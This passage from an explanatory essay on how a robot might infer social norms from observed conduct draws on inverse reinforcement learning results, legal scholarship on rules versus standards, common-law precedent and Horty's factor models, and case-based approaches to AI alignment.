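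### Assumptions that observation can't supply

People judge what others want, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some prior beliefs beyond a preference for simplicity, and call these beliefs normative assumptions. These assumptions cover which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. One example would be that someone who swears at a departing bus probably wanted to catch it.

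Looking inside a person's brain might help show what they want. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a full house that only four tens can beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have decided from his manner that he has the tens. If we could see how her brain reached the decision, we could tell whether she was using the cards or his manner. But we would first have to know which parts of her brain represent what.

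*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that simplicity isn't enough and proposes the more practical step of collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is known. At the office, a researcher could offer volunteers a prize for reaching the door quickly, study their mistakes, and use the results to interpret everyone else's behaviour. This still assumes that the volunteers wanted the prize and that people plan the same way when no prize is offered.

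An observer who assumes less about how a person chooses can infer less about her preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes only that the observed person is a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero with practice. In general, the observer can then infer only which action she prefers in each situation. The observer would learn that the walker prefers the path, but not whether she finds the lawn slightly worse or unacceptable. An observer who assumes that the walker chooses by a formula like Ziebart's can also estimate how much she prefers the path.

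### Where simplicity does help

A preference for simple rewards can help once the planner is fixed. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour still leaves one aspect of the reward undetermined. A learner can assign a number to any place, add it to the reward when people arrive and subtract it when they leave, without changing what they do.

This is harmless until the robot discounts the future differently from the walkers. Suppose the walkers count each step 0.9 times as much as the one before. A learner could infer a reward of 900 for stepping onto the forecourt and −1,000 for stepping off it one step later. The walkers discount the −1,000 to −900, so the two cancel. But a robot that uses a factor of 0.99 discounts it only to −990, which gives crossing the forecourt a total of −90. The robot will then detour around the forecourt, even though nobody minds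 anyone crossing it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under all the standard models, any error in this factor or in how the environment responds to actions, however small, can lead to a badly wrong reward.

A learner that preferred simple rewards would leave the forecourt out. Skalse and Abate say that if the true reward is probably simple, a learner that looks for a simple one will probably end up close to it. But this holds only if errors in the planner do little harm among simple rewards, which they warn may not be true. It also requires some reason to think that people's wants are simple. Without restrictions on the true reward, a learner's preference among the rewards that fit the observed conduct can at best halve the worst-case error.

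Watching people in several environments can also help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that the learned reward carries over to new environments if the observed ones differ in the right ways. This doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because a planner that is indifferent to the reward can still reproduce what people do in every environment.

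### "They never walk on the grass"

A prohibition is only one explanation for conduct that nobody engages in:

| Explanation | Why people keep off the grass | Does it give the robot a reason to keep off? | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | They expect one another to | Yes | Others object when someone crosses |
| Taste | They dislike wet shoes | No | They cross when they are late enough |
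| Habit | They take the path without thinking about it | No | They keep to the path after their reason for it has gone |
| Inability | The ground is too soft for their bicycles | Only if it is too soft for the robot | They try to cross and get stuck |

In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, a taste is part of the reward, and a habit is a planner that is indifferent to the reward for a single choice. An inability removes an option, while a rule removes it only for people who comply. Each explanation adds about one fact about grass, so their description lengths are similar and a preference for simplicity doesn't help choose between them. A learner that records everything as reward loses these distinctions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly criticizes researchers for using "reward" to mean preferences, goals, intentions and values alike.

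Experiments can separate some of these explanations. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe a classic test for habit in which an experimenter moves the water in a maze. A rat that stops going to the old spot was after the water, while one that keeps going has a habit. At the office, a similar test might be to close a coffee stall beside the path. People who then start crossing the lawn had been taking the path for the coffee. Those who stay on the path may be acting from habit or following a rule.

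Sometimes a simple preference can't explain what someone does. Suppose someone arrives by the north path on some days and the south path on others, but always leaves the way she came. A fixed preference for one path can't explain this, because she would then leave by that path however she had arrived. Abel and Ho cite a general proof that some sets of acceptable behaviour don't correspond to any reward that depends only on the present situation.

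Objections are the best evidence for a rule, but a learner still needs a normative assumption to interpret them. A learner that took the gardener for an anti-greedy planner would conclude that he shouts at people when he is pleased with them. Nearly everybody assumes that shouting expresses disapproval, and a designer can easily supply that assumption.

Constraint-learning algorithms avoid most of these difficulties by assuming both the planner and the reward, then attributing any behavior these don't explain to constraints. They can therefore mistake anything missing from the assumed reward for a prohibition. Suppose there is no rule, but walkers dislike grass by 3 units of reward, which the designer has left out. Under the e^R formula, about 3% of walks would still cross the lawn, so the robot would have about a 50% chance of seeing no crossings in 21 walks and inferring a ban. After 100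 walks, that chance falls to 4%. But if the dislike were 10 units, only about one walk in 33,000 would cross, and the robot would probably never learn that there is no ban.

This risk was lower in Scobee and Sastry's test with volunteers, because a reward learned on the empty floor already reflects people's tastes and habits. The equivalent at the office would be recordings made before the gardener reseeded the lawn.

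## When does the law prefer simple rules, detailed rules or standards?

The robot at the office door is trying to infer a norm that people already hold, whereas lawmakers decide what the norm will be and can also choose its form. Legal scholars have argued for decades about the burdens each form places on the people who follow or enforce it. A robot faces some of the same burdens when it has finished watching and has to store what it learned. It could store one blanket ban, a long list of cases, or a general aim to apply to each case as it comes up.

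### Two separate choices

In law, a rule has its content fixed before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. The content of a standard is decided afterwards, so a driver told to drive at a "reasonable speed" may find out only in court whether 60 was reasonable.

Many writers run this choice together with the choice between simple and detailed laws. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, separates them, and all four combinations are possible:

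| | Content fixed before people drive | Content fixed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 55 miles an hour on every road | "Reasonable speed", where the court looks only at how fast other cars were going |
| Detailed | A table of limits by road, weather and vehicle | "Reasonable speed", where the court weighs visibility, traffic, brakes and the reason for the trip |

Not every standard belongs in the bottom row. A court could in principle consider everything, but *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) argues that no court has the time. For example, nobody commissions extensive expert studies for a negligence case with modest stakes. A tax code also draws far more distinctions than a jury would if asked simply how much tax a person ought to pay.

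The choice between broad and narrow rules resembles the choice between simple and detailed laws. "Keep off all grass" is a broad rule, but it isn't a standard, since anyone can tell in advance what it forbids. The match is still loose. Simple and detailed laws differ in precision, meaning how finely they distinguish one kind of conduct from another, and a very imprecise law could forbid everything or, as Kaplow notes, permit everything.

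The differences between the columns are also a matter of degree. A ban on releasing "hazardous substances" is worded as a standard but works almost like a list of chemicals if everyone knows that the courts will rely on a recent government study. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) describes how rules can become standards and how standards can become more like rules. A 65 mph limit is still a rule if judges occasionally excuse a driver taking a sick friend to hospital, but it becomes a standard if they excuse people often and unpredictably. A standard becomes more like a rule when courts treat their earlier decisions as binding.

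### When is a rule worth writing?

To ban particular chemicals, a legislature has to find out which ones are dangerous and in what amounts. It can ban "hazardous" chemicals without this research, but a list is easier to use later because factory owners and judges only have to look chemicals up.

Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs 10 to write and 4 to apply. After n uses, the rule has cost 100 + n and the standard 10 + 4n, so they cost the same at 30 uses. After that the rule is cheaper, and at 1,000 uses it has cost 1,100 while the standard has cost 4,010.

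Kaplow favours rules for conduct that recurs constantly, such as disposing of dry-cleaning fluid. Thousands of small shops could hardly study the chemistry themselves, and it would be wasteful if they all did. If hardly anyone handles a substance, most of the situations a rule would cover may never arise. People use a rule whenever they consult it before acting, so a rule with very few court cases may still be in constant use. Negligence cases, by contrast, are very common, but some involve accidents so peculiar that no one could sensibly have written a rule for them.

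Frequency isn't enough to justify a rule if the cases differ too much. Korobkin points out that standards do better where many different facts matter, or where the right answer changes quickly. A safety device may be too expensive to require this year and cheap next year. A rule about the device would need rewriting, whereas a standard that requires cost-justified precautions would cover both years. Kaplow is less persuaded by the point about change, since legislatures often revise tax codes, and it isn't obvious that negligence law keeps up with events any better.

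Standards based on common practice can be easy to follow. Korobkin imagines a manufacturer who wants to dump waste in a landfill near some houses. If the law allows dumping "where reasonable", the manufacturer has to study the health risks, the neighbourhood and the alternatives. If it allows whatever is normal in the trade, the manufacturer can look at what competitors do, which may be easier than reading a complicated rule. The law then relies on citizens to infer the norm from the conduct they observe.

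### How much detail will people learn?

Detail allows penalties to match the harm that people do, but only people who learn the detail will respond to it. Kaplow (1995), in *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules*, works out what follows. Say lorries carry chemicals through a town. Half the loads are mild and do 2 units of harm per trip, and half are dangerous and do 10. A simple rule charges 6 for every trip. A detailed rule charges 2 or 10, but it costs a driver 1 to find out which kind of load he has. Under the detailed rule, his choice depends on what the trip is worth to him:

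- If it is worth less than 4, he stays out of town without checking.
- If it is worth between 4 and 8, he checks, then drives through with a mild load and stays out with a dangerous one.
- If it is worth more than 8, he drives through without checking and pays whatever the charge turns out to be.

Only drivers in the middle group behave differently under the detailed rule. A driver whose trip is worth 6 gains nothing on average under the simple rule, since the charge cancels the benefit. Under the detailed rule, checking costs him 1 every time and he gains 4 half the time, so he gains 1 on average. If checking costs 2 or more, nobody checks, and the detailed rule has the same effect as the simple one but costs more to write.

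Some familiar complaints about complicated laws are less convincing if people learn the details only when it is worthwhile. Most drivers never carry dangerous chemicals and will ignore the rules about which routes to take, but that does no harm as long as the few regular carriers learn them. High total spending on compliance may likewise mean that the distinctions matter to many people. Kaplow's case for detailed rules is weaker where courts have trouble checking the facts, because a court has to establish what was in the lorry even when the answer would have made no difference to the driver.

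### Rules that miss their purpose

A rule is overinclusive if it forbids conduct that its purpose gives no reason to forbid, and underinclusive if it allows conduct that its purpose gives reason to forbid. *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) uses the example of the American rule that airline pilots must retire at 60. The rule's purpose is roughly to stop pilots from flying once the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of replacing them. It is overinclusive because many pilots over 60 are still safe, and underinclusive because some under 60 aren't.

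Diver compares that rule with two alternatives on three qualities. A rule is transparent if its words have a clear meaning that its audience shares, accessible if people can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the behaviour the policymaker wanted.

| Nobody may fly a commercial aircraft if they ... | Transparent | Accessible | Congruent |
|---|---|---|---|
| are past their 60th birthday | Yes | Yes | No, it grounds many safe pilots |
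| pose an unreasonable risk of an accident | No | Doubtful, since one judgement depends on many others | Only if readers and the policymaker agree on what is unreasonable |
| fall in a forbidden part of tables covering age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and so on | Yes | No | Possibly |

It is hard to write a good exception to the age-60 rule for older pilots in good condition. The phrase "reasonably healthy" is vague, and a full set of medical tables is hard to use. Diver also suggests exempting anyone who can lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes, which is perfectly clear but has little to do with flying. That exemption is close to being gerrymandered, as is Diver's example of a rule that is only transparent, a ban on pilots whose surnames end in a vowel.

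A rule is overinclusive if it covers more than its purpose requires, whereas an inferred prohibition is overbroad if it covers more than the norm actually in force. A robot that watched airline pilots and inferred that they must stop flying at 60 would have had the norm right, even though the norm was overinclusive because it also grounded safe pilots. If the robot had inferred instead that only dangerous pilots must stop, it would have identified the purpose but got the norm wrong.

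Diver also describes a way to measure the three qualities. A researcher gives a sample of people some hypothetical cases and asks them to apply the rule. The share of answers that match what the policymaker wanted measures congruence, the people's agreement with one another measures transparency, and the time they take measures accessibility. Diver considered this expensive and only a proxy for what matters. The method would work just as well for an inferred rule, but to test the rule's fidelity, the researcher would replace the policymaker's answers with those of the people who hold the norm.

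### Who has the numbers?

Diver argues that lawmakers should choose the version with the greatest net benefit to society. Posner objects in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* that this requires far more information than a legislature has. Even just choosing between a rule and a standard requires knowing what each costs to write or enforce, how likely accidents are when people know the law and when they don't, how much harm accidents do, and what lawyers charge.

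A legislature that held hearings thorough enough to get all those numbers would also learn what the law should contain, so it might as well write the rule. Shorter hearings that only compared the two forms would also cost money, and the legislature would first have to work out whether they were worth holding, and before that whether it was worth working that out. Posner argues that in practice courts and legislatures mostly imitate earlier law. Posner grants that a model can still help people notice things worth considering, and doesn't think the regress is fatal to economics in general.

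A designer deciding how heavily to penalise long rules is in a similar position, since a survey of real norms may not be worth its cost. But the designer has one advantage over Posner's legislature, because a robot can log how often it needs each rule.

### Waiting and watching

Regulators can also get some of the missing information by writing a standard and seeing what people do. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) analyses this for a regulator that has to set one capital requirement for all banks. Capital absorbs a bank's losses, and only the banks know what it would cost them to hold more.

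Suppose extra capital in a bank is worth 5 to the public, and costs some banks 3 and others 8. Requiring it gains 2 for each low-cost bank and loses 3 for each high-cost one, so the requirement is worthwhile if more than 60% of banks are low-cost. A regulator who guesses that half are low-cost and writes a rule will leave the requirement low. If the regulator only asks for "due care", low-cost banks have a reason to raise the capital straight away, because catching up later costs more. If 80% of all banks do so, the regulator learns that the guess was wrong. The drawback is that banks that misjudge the eventual requirement waste money by raising too much capital or adjusting late.

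This regulator infers what to require from observed conduct, and a norm learner might share the method's weaknesses. A bank large enough to affect the result may deliberately hold back from adjusting. If late adjustment is very expensive, the bank knows that the regulator won't insist on it, and the regulator would have done better to set a rule at the start. If there are many small banks, none can sway the outcome. Similarly, a robot that learns from thousands of unrelated walkers is hard to manipulate, but a courier firm that supplies most of the recordings could teach the robot whatever suits the firm.

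Kotowski and colleagues also mention that banks expecting a ban on particular activities avoid any that it might cover, which makes the regulator more likely to ban those activities. Something similar could happen at the office if people avoid the park because they suspect that somebody might object. The robot would count their caution as evidence for "keep off all grass". Uncertainty about a standard does seem to make people cautious. Under negligence law, a little extra care can save someone from paying for a whole accident, so people who are unsure what the law requires may take too much care.

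People also draw conclusions from the authorities' conduct. *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (Almendares and Gilbert, 2021) examines what happens when a state doesn't enforce its laws. If police ignore a car doing 70 in a 55 zone, other drivers can tell that enforcement is weak, and some will speed. If the law requires only a reasonable speed, drivers may conclude that the police thought 70 was reasonable, and may go on complying with a law that nobody can enforce. For a learner, then, silence after an act is good evidence of permission only if someone would have objected to a violation, since people who have given up objecting are silent too.

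A short standard can also produce conduct that seems to follow many narrow rules. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty*, argue that people guess what a standard requires partly from their own circumstances. A driver with good brakes, for example, may think a higher speed is reasonable than a driver with worn brakes would. They see this as useful because behaviour then adapts to differences that the law doesn't mention. But a robot that observed these drivers might infer a separate speed limit for each kind of car, even though they were all following the same standard of driving at a reasonable speed.

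Korobkin adds that people don't always respond to laws rationally, and that their biases may affect rules and standards differently. One is hindsight bias, which makes an outcome seem more predictable once it has happened. It would presumably distort decisions more under a standard, because the court already knows that the car crashed when it decides whether the speed was reasonable. Korobkin also thinks that a law's form can change what people believe they are entitled to and how well the law signals the community's norms. If so, rewriting a norm as a rule could change the norm.

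### Does AI favour rules or standards?

Casey and Niblett (2015) predicted in *The Death of Rules and Standards* that lawmakers would no longer have to choose between rules and standards. Lawmakers would set a complex goal, and machines would translate it into what they call micro-directives, "a vast catalog of simple commands for all possible scenarios". A driver might then see a single speed limit, calculated for the car, the road and the weather. That would combine the certainty of a rule with the fine adjustment that people hope for from a standard.

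Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that the same progress in computing will make standards more common. Standards let the law develop as courts apply them to new facts, but their great drawback is that nobody is sure how a court will apply them. Better legal search and prediction reduce this uncertainty while still letting the law develop.

The disagreement is partly about which cost will fall. In the earlier example, the rule became cheaper than the standard after 30 uses. If machines cut the cost of writing the rule from 100 to 25, it becomes cheaper after only 5 uses, as Casey and Niblett would expect. If they cut the cost of applying the standard from 4 to 1.5, the rule doesn't become cheaper until 180 uses. If they do both, the rule again becomes cheaper after 30 uses. So cheaper legal work doesn't by itself favour rules or standards.

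Prediction is also less reliable when judges are inconsistent, and Bernstein (2025) argues in *The Rule of Law's Lack of Rules* that they often are. Bernstein criticises the US Supreme Court for relying on standards it created, which are flexible but give lower courts so much discretion that the results are often inconsistent and unworkable. Software could perhaps predict how each judge will rule, but that wouldn't help someone who has to act before knowing who the judge will be.

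Micro-directives also require somebody to supply the goal, and this problem matters more for a robot that learns by watching. A legislature can debate a goal and write it down, but nobody has written down what the lawn norm is for. If a machine started with the wrong goal, the many precise commands it derived would be wrong too.

### What carries over to a robot that infers rules

The argument from frequency applies to robots almost unchanged. A company whose 10,000 robots each meet 20 patches of grass a day applies its grass rule 200,000 times a day, so it is worth a lot of work to settle that rule beforehand. But a burst water main may leave the lawn as the only way to the door just once in a robot's lifetime, and for that case the robot would probably do better with a general idea of what people there would accept.

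An AI system can remember detailed rules with little effort. If the lorries drove themselves and checking cost nothing, the detailed charges would affect every trip worth between 2 and 10, rather than only those worth between 4 and 8. But Kaplow's cost of information also includes finding out about one's own conduct, for instance by testing what is in the waste. A robot can easily store an exception for newly seeded grass and still be unable to tell new grass from old.

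Detailed rules are harder for lawmakers to write, but for a system that infers rules from conduct, the difficulty is getting enough evidence. At the office door, the list of seven banned routes needed far more walks as evidence than the short lawn rule did, and more memory wouldn't have reduced the number. Evidence is scarcest in rare situations, where the robot has few recordings or none. The law also tends to fall back on standards in those situations.

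Predictability matters as much as it does in law, but for different people. The robot knows its own rules. The pedestrian who wants to know whether it will swerve doesn't, and neither does the owner who has to check that it learned the right thing. Suppose its constraints are in a neural network that nobody can read. They have been settled since training ended, yet to the pedestrian they are more like a standard, because she learns what they require only by seeing what the robot does. Kaplow's test supports her view of the matter, since it depends on how much content people actually understand in advance. "Keep off all grass" may therefore be worth some loss of fidelity if people nearby can learn it in an afternoon. (Predictability has its own costs. Kaplow observes that precise laws help tax evaders, and people who know exactly what a robot will never do can take advantage of it.)

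The harm from errors also matters here, and it can make a robot act on a broader rule than the one its evidence best supports. Suppose a detour round a patch of grass does 1 unit of harm and driving over new seed does 50. The robot should then go round any patch with more than a 2% chance of being off limits, even if there is a 95% chance that it may cross. If it is carrying heart medicine and the detour does 40 units of harm, it should cross unless the chance that the patch is off limits is above 80%. A robot that treats its constraints as absolute can't redo this calculation in each case, so its designer has to guess both harms in advance when deciding how much evidence a prohibition needs.

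## How do courts settle the breadth of a rule drawn from past cases?

Much of English and American law, including most of the law on contracts and accidents, grew out of judges' decisions in particular disputes. When a new dispute arises, judges infer a rule that covers it from earlier decisions, which is roughly what the robot does with its recordings. Judges have better evidence, since every decided case has a winner and usually pages of reasons, but they too have to work out how broadly each decision applies.

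A precedent is a decision on a disputed point of law that later courts have to respect, often even when they think it was wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, most cases don't create one, because the two sides agree about the law and dispute only what happened.

### From a snail to a rule

Lawyers separate the facts of a case from its holding, the court's ruling on the point of law. The ground of the decision that binds later courts is the ratio decidendi, or ratio for short. Nothing else the judges say is binding.

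The breadth of the ratio depends on how one describes the facts. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman drank from an opaque bottle of ginger beer, found that it contained a decomposing snail, and fell ill. The court held the manufacturer liable although she had no contract with it. The ginger beer was a drink, a consumable, an article for human use, and a thing that can injure people if made carelessly. The decision covers lemonade if the ginger beer is described as a drink, and the last description extends it to ladders as well.

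The court's reasons usually support one level of description over the others. But judges rarely state their own ratio, the rule on which the decision rests, and when they do, their exact wording isn't binding. *A Formal Model of Ratio Decidendi* notes that legal scholars dispute whether a ratio exists at all, although a working system of precedent assumes that they can roughly agree on it.

Arthur Goodhart, an American legal scholar, proposed ignoring the court's stated ruling and looking for the "material facts" that its result depended on. His method doesn't settle how broadly to describe those facts. Suppose a trustee wrongly gives away trust property, and a court orders the recipient to return it because she didn't pay. The material fact could be that she paid nothing, that she paid less than a reasonable price, or that she paid less than the best price on the market. All three are true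 of her, but they produce different rules for a later recipient who paid a little. Lücke, who thinks Goodhart's theory is the best so far, answers that a fact is material if it matters for justifying the decision. A later court therefore has to know the rule's purpose to know how broad it is.

### Poison, a flywheel and a car

In 1842 an English court ruled that a mail-coach driver couldn't sue the man who had supplied an unsafe coach, because the supplier's contract was with the Postmaster General. American courts took over the rule that a maker owes care only to its own customer. Edward Levi's *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949) made famous the way they then made exceptions for dangerous products. Three decisions of New York's highest court show the process:

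- In *Thomas v. Winchester* (1852), a drug maker had labelled a jar of belladonna, a poison, as dandelion extract. It passed through two dealers to a woman who took it and fell ill. The maker was liable.
- In *Loop v. Litchfield* (1870), the flywheel of a circular saw burst and killed a man who was leasing the machine from its buyer. The maker was not liable.
- In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a car wheel with rotten spokes collapsed and injured the owner, who had bought the car from a dealer. The maker was liable.

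| A maker is liable to strangers for carelessly made ... | Poison (liable) | Flywheel (not liable) | Car (liable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| poisons with the wrong label | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| things that are dangerous by nature, such as poison, guns and explosives | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| things that are likely to injure people if badly made | Fits | Needs an exception | Fits |
| goods of any kind | Fits | Needs an exception | Fits |

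All four rules agreed with the New York decision of 1852. In 1870 the court preferred the second, and contrasted the flywheel with things like gunpowder and loaded rifles. But by 1916 the same court had also held the makers of a painter's scaffold and a coffee urn liable, though neither product is much like poison. Judge Benjamin Cardozo therefore adopted the third rule, and added that the maker must know that people other than the buyer will use the product without testing it again. He explained the flywheel decision by the facts of the case, in which the maker had pointed out the flaw to a buyer who wanted a cheap wheel, and the wheel had lasted five years.

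The outcomes alone fit both the third rule and the fourth, but Cardozo's reasons separate them because they rest on danger. Even so, his broad rule took time to spread. Van Detta (2026) argues in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* that New York's lower appeal courts slowed it down.

In an early AI paper, Rissland and Collins used this line of cases as an example of learning a legal concept. But people seldom take a clear case to the highest court, so the decisions cluster near the edge of the rule and aren't random draws from everything it covers. The size principle is therefore a poor guide here. Three poison cases in a row wouldn't be good evidence that makers are liable only for poison, and a single decision about a scaffold can move the boundary a long way.

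### Distinguishing a case

A court that thinks a precedent reaches too far can distinguish it by pointing to a difference in the facts and making a narrower ruling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two formal limits. The new ruling must keep every condition in the old ratio, and it must still produce the old result on the old facts.

Suppose the ratio of the trust case is that anyone who wrongly receives trust property without paying for it must return it. A later recipient also paid nothing, but she has used the property as security for a loan and would be worse off if she gave it back. The later court can add "unless she has relied on it to her disadvantage" to the rule, because the first recipient had not relied on the property in that way.

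Even a court too junior to overrule a precedent may distinguish it, so a rule that is too broad is fairly easy to narrow. But each change makes the rule longer, and the two formal limits on distinguishing do little to stop courts from adding arbitrary exceptions. A court may only add conditions to the rule, and the narrowed rule must still support the result in the precedent. The exception "unless she received it on a Saturday" satisfies both limits if the recipient in the precedent received hers on another day.

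The encyclopedia describes a view of precedent that would exclude the Saturday exception. On this view, the first court decided that some reasons outweighed others on the facts before it, and later courts must treat that judgement as correct. They may depart from it only if a new fact gives a better reason for a different result, and the day of the week doesn't. This is hard to apply when the later judge thinks the first decision was a mistake. She has to decide whether a new fact is enough to change the result, even though she thinks the original reasons never justified that result. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander doubts that judges can generally make such comparisons.

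### Analogy without a theory

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks judges can mostly do without general rules by comparing the new case with decided ones and stating only the low-level principle they need to explain the result. Caputo (2026) explains in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that Sunstein values this approach partly because people who disagree about fundamentals can still agree about cases. Sunstein calls such an agreement "incompletely theorized". For example, a gardener who wants to protect grass seed and a manager who wants to impress visitors can agree that couriers should stay off an office lawn. They don't need to discuss whether the same rule should apply in a park, where they might disagree.

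*Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) contrasts this with the view of the philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who regarded rules as the core of the law and cases as a way of clarifying them. Hart worried that examples don't show which details to copy. A boy who watches his father take off his hat on entering a church can't tell whether it matters which hand his father used.

Analogy limits a rule's breadth because close similarities count for more than remote ones. If people may lawfully consent to a tattoo, they can probably consent to a decorative branding, but the legality of boxing is much weaker support for allowing other consensual injuries. Courts also decline to extend decisions they think are wrong. English law long held that a husband couldn't commit rape against his wife, and by the twentieth century that rule seemed so objectionable that nobody proposed applying it to unmarried couples.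 A learner that looked only for the simplest pattern in the cases might well have proposed that extension.

The obvious objection to reasoning by analogy is that any two things are alike in endless ways. A knife is like a gun if the question is about weapons, and like a teaspoon if it is about cutlery. Analogy therefore requires a separate account of which similarities matter.

Sunstein replies that general principles do worse. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld compulsory sterilisation and cited compulsory vaccination as a precedent. Sunstein argues that Holmes was really reasoning from the public welfare, a principle general enough to justify almost anything, and didn't test it against narrower principles that would also have explained the earlier cases. Sunstein seems right about how one precedent became a disastrously overbroad rule, but this doesn't answer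 the objection. Caputo reports that Sunstein later accepted that judges need some principle for choosing between analogies.

### Fit and justification

Ronald Dworkin, Sunstein's main opponent in this debate, wanted judges to start from principles. His ideal judge lists several that could decide the case and discards those that don't match most of the important precedents. She checks the rest against the wider law, then picks the one that gives the legal record its strongest moral justification.

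In Dworkin's main example, a mother suffered severe shock when she saw her family at a hospital after a road accident. Earlier courts had compensated people who were at the scene or arrived soon after. One of Dworkin's six candidate principles would allow compensation for shock suffered at the scene but not for shock suffered later. He rejected it because no principle of justice supports drawing the line there. A rule that draws such an arbitrary line fails this test even if it matches every decided case.

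Dworkin's "fit" is close to a likelihood, since both measure how well a rule agrees with the cases so far. Good fit is evidence of fidelity but doesn't guarantee it. His moral test resembles a prior because it ranks the rules that the evidence leaves open, though it favours more just rules instead of the shorter ones that a parsimony prior favours. Enough evidence can outweigh a parsimony prior, but Dworkin treats fit as a rough threshold, and the choice among principles that pass it is mainly moral.

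This suits a judge, who may be entitled to improve the law as she applies it. A robot that reasoned the same way would tend to infer the norms people ought to have, so it would be less accurate where their real norms are unjust or merely silly. Dworkin also conceded that a judge's balancing of principles may come down to feel or instinct, which makes it hard for others to predict. Alexander objects that if some precedents are wrong, a principle that fits them will be wrong too, and it isn't clear why a judge should then follow it in a new case.

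### Precedent as a ranking of reasons

The philosopher John Horty made the constraint of precedent exact enough for a computer to check. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) sets out his two models. Both describe a case by its factors, which are legally relevant facts that each favour one side. A decided case consists of the factors present, F, the winner, and the reason, X, which is the set of winning factors that the court considered sufficient. If the plaintiff wins, the decision ranks

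X > F ∩ D

where D is the set of all factors that favour defendants, so F ∩ D contains those present in this case. A later court may decide as it likes unless its decision would reverse a ranking that earlier cases have fixed.

Take a simplified version of the Buick case. Three factors can favour the injured person: the thing is dangerous if badly made, strangers will use it, and nobody will test it again. Three can favour the maker: there is no contract, the buyer knew of the flaw, and somebody has altered the thing since. These six factors allow 64 combinations. Buick's case had all three of the first kind and, of the second, only the missing contract. How many combinations the decision settles depends on the reason the court gives:

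| Reason for the decision | Combinations that the injured person must now win |
|---|---|
| Dangerous, used by strangers, and not tested again | 2 of 64 |
| Dangerous and used by strangers | 4 of 64 |
| Dangerous | 8 of 64 |

Each condition that the court leaves out of its reason doubles the reach of the decision, so here the shorter rule is the broader one. Horty's stricter "result model" counts every factor on the winning side, whatever reason the court gave, so the reach is 2. In both models, a later court is free to decide for the maker if the maker has a new factor in its favour, such as the buyer knowing of the flaw. This is called distinguishing, and it can't be ad hoc in the way the Saturday exception was, because Saturday isn't a factor.

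But someone has to write the list of factors, and the words they choose settle much of the rule's breadth in advance. If the list contains "poison" and not "dangerous if badly made", the 1852 decision can never be extended to cover a scaffold. The same thing happened when the robot's map had no label for grass.

Inconsistent precedents are another problem. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which one plaintiff wins and another loses with a stronger case. The result model then requires a third case to be decided for both sides. A court can overrule one of the decisions, but a robot that learns from careless people would need a way to discount their mistakes.

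### Case law for AI systems

Caputo argues that judges and AI models face the same problem, since both have to extend past examples to situations nobody foresaw. In this comparison, a model's training data corresponds to precedent. Training a model on written principles resembles Dworkin's approach, and training it on judged cases resembles Sunstein's. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) builds Horty's logic of competing reasons into a learning agent, where the priorities between reasons can depend on context.

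The case-based approach first requires a collection of cases. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, propose a way to build one and try parts of it on legal advice. They gathered 33 questions that people might ask a chatbot, many of them from Reddit. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which kinds of answer were appropriate and which facts affected that. For a question about a mobile-game company that sells its users' data, one such fact was whether any users were children. A language model then writes variants of each question that differ in one of these facts, and members of the public rate possible answers to them.

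The variants are meant to show where a rule stops. If people's verdict changes when a user's age drops from 18 to 17 and nothing else differs, age matters and the boundary is at 18. The same method could work at the office, by asking staff about a lawn that is identical except that the grass is mature. With ten yes-or-no features, changing one at a time takes only ten variants, while testing every combination takes 1,024. But changing one at a time will miss features that matter only together.

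Feng and colleagues didn't train or test a model on their repository. Caputo, who has since begun working with the group, adds that letting experts choose the features narrows the possible rules before the public has a say. Caputo proposes that people choose principles such as fairness, a model generate cases that test them, and people then judge those cases. If people with different principles reach the same verdict on a case, it would become a fixed point for the model to reason from.

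Experimental evidence suggests that past cases can guide decisions better than written rules. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, asked 95 people and several language models to reproduce the judgements of five groups. Three were Reddit communities that had kept or removed comments, and two were groups of people who had rated how toxic posts were. In one condition, participants used the group's written guidelines to decide. In the other, they saw the 15 most similar past cases and marked which ones applied, and the decisions in those cases determined the answer.

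| Group whose judgements they had to match | Gain from cases, people | Gain from cases, language models |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who had seen toxic posts but not been targets | 16.7 points | 23.6 points |
| Raters who had been targets | 19.1 points | 20.8 points |
| Coronavirus community | 23.3 points | 23.9 points |
| Games community | 16.0 points | 32.9 points |
| AmItheAsshole community | 3.3 points (not significant) | 10.6 points (not significant) |

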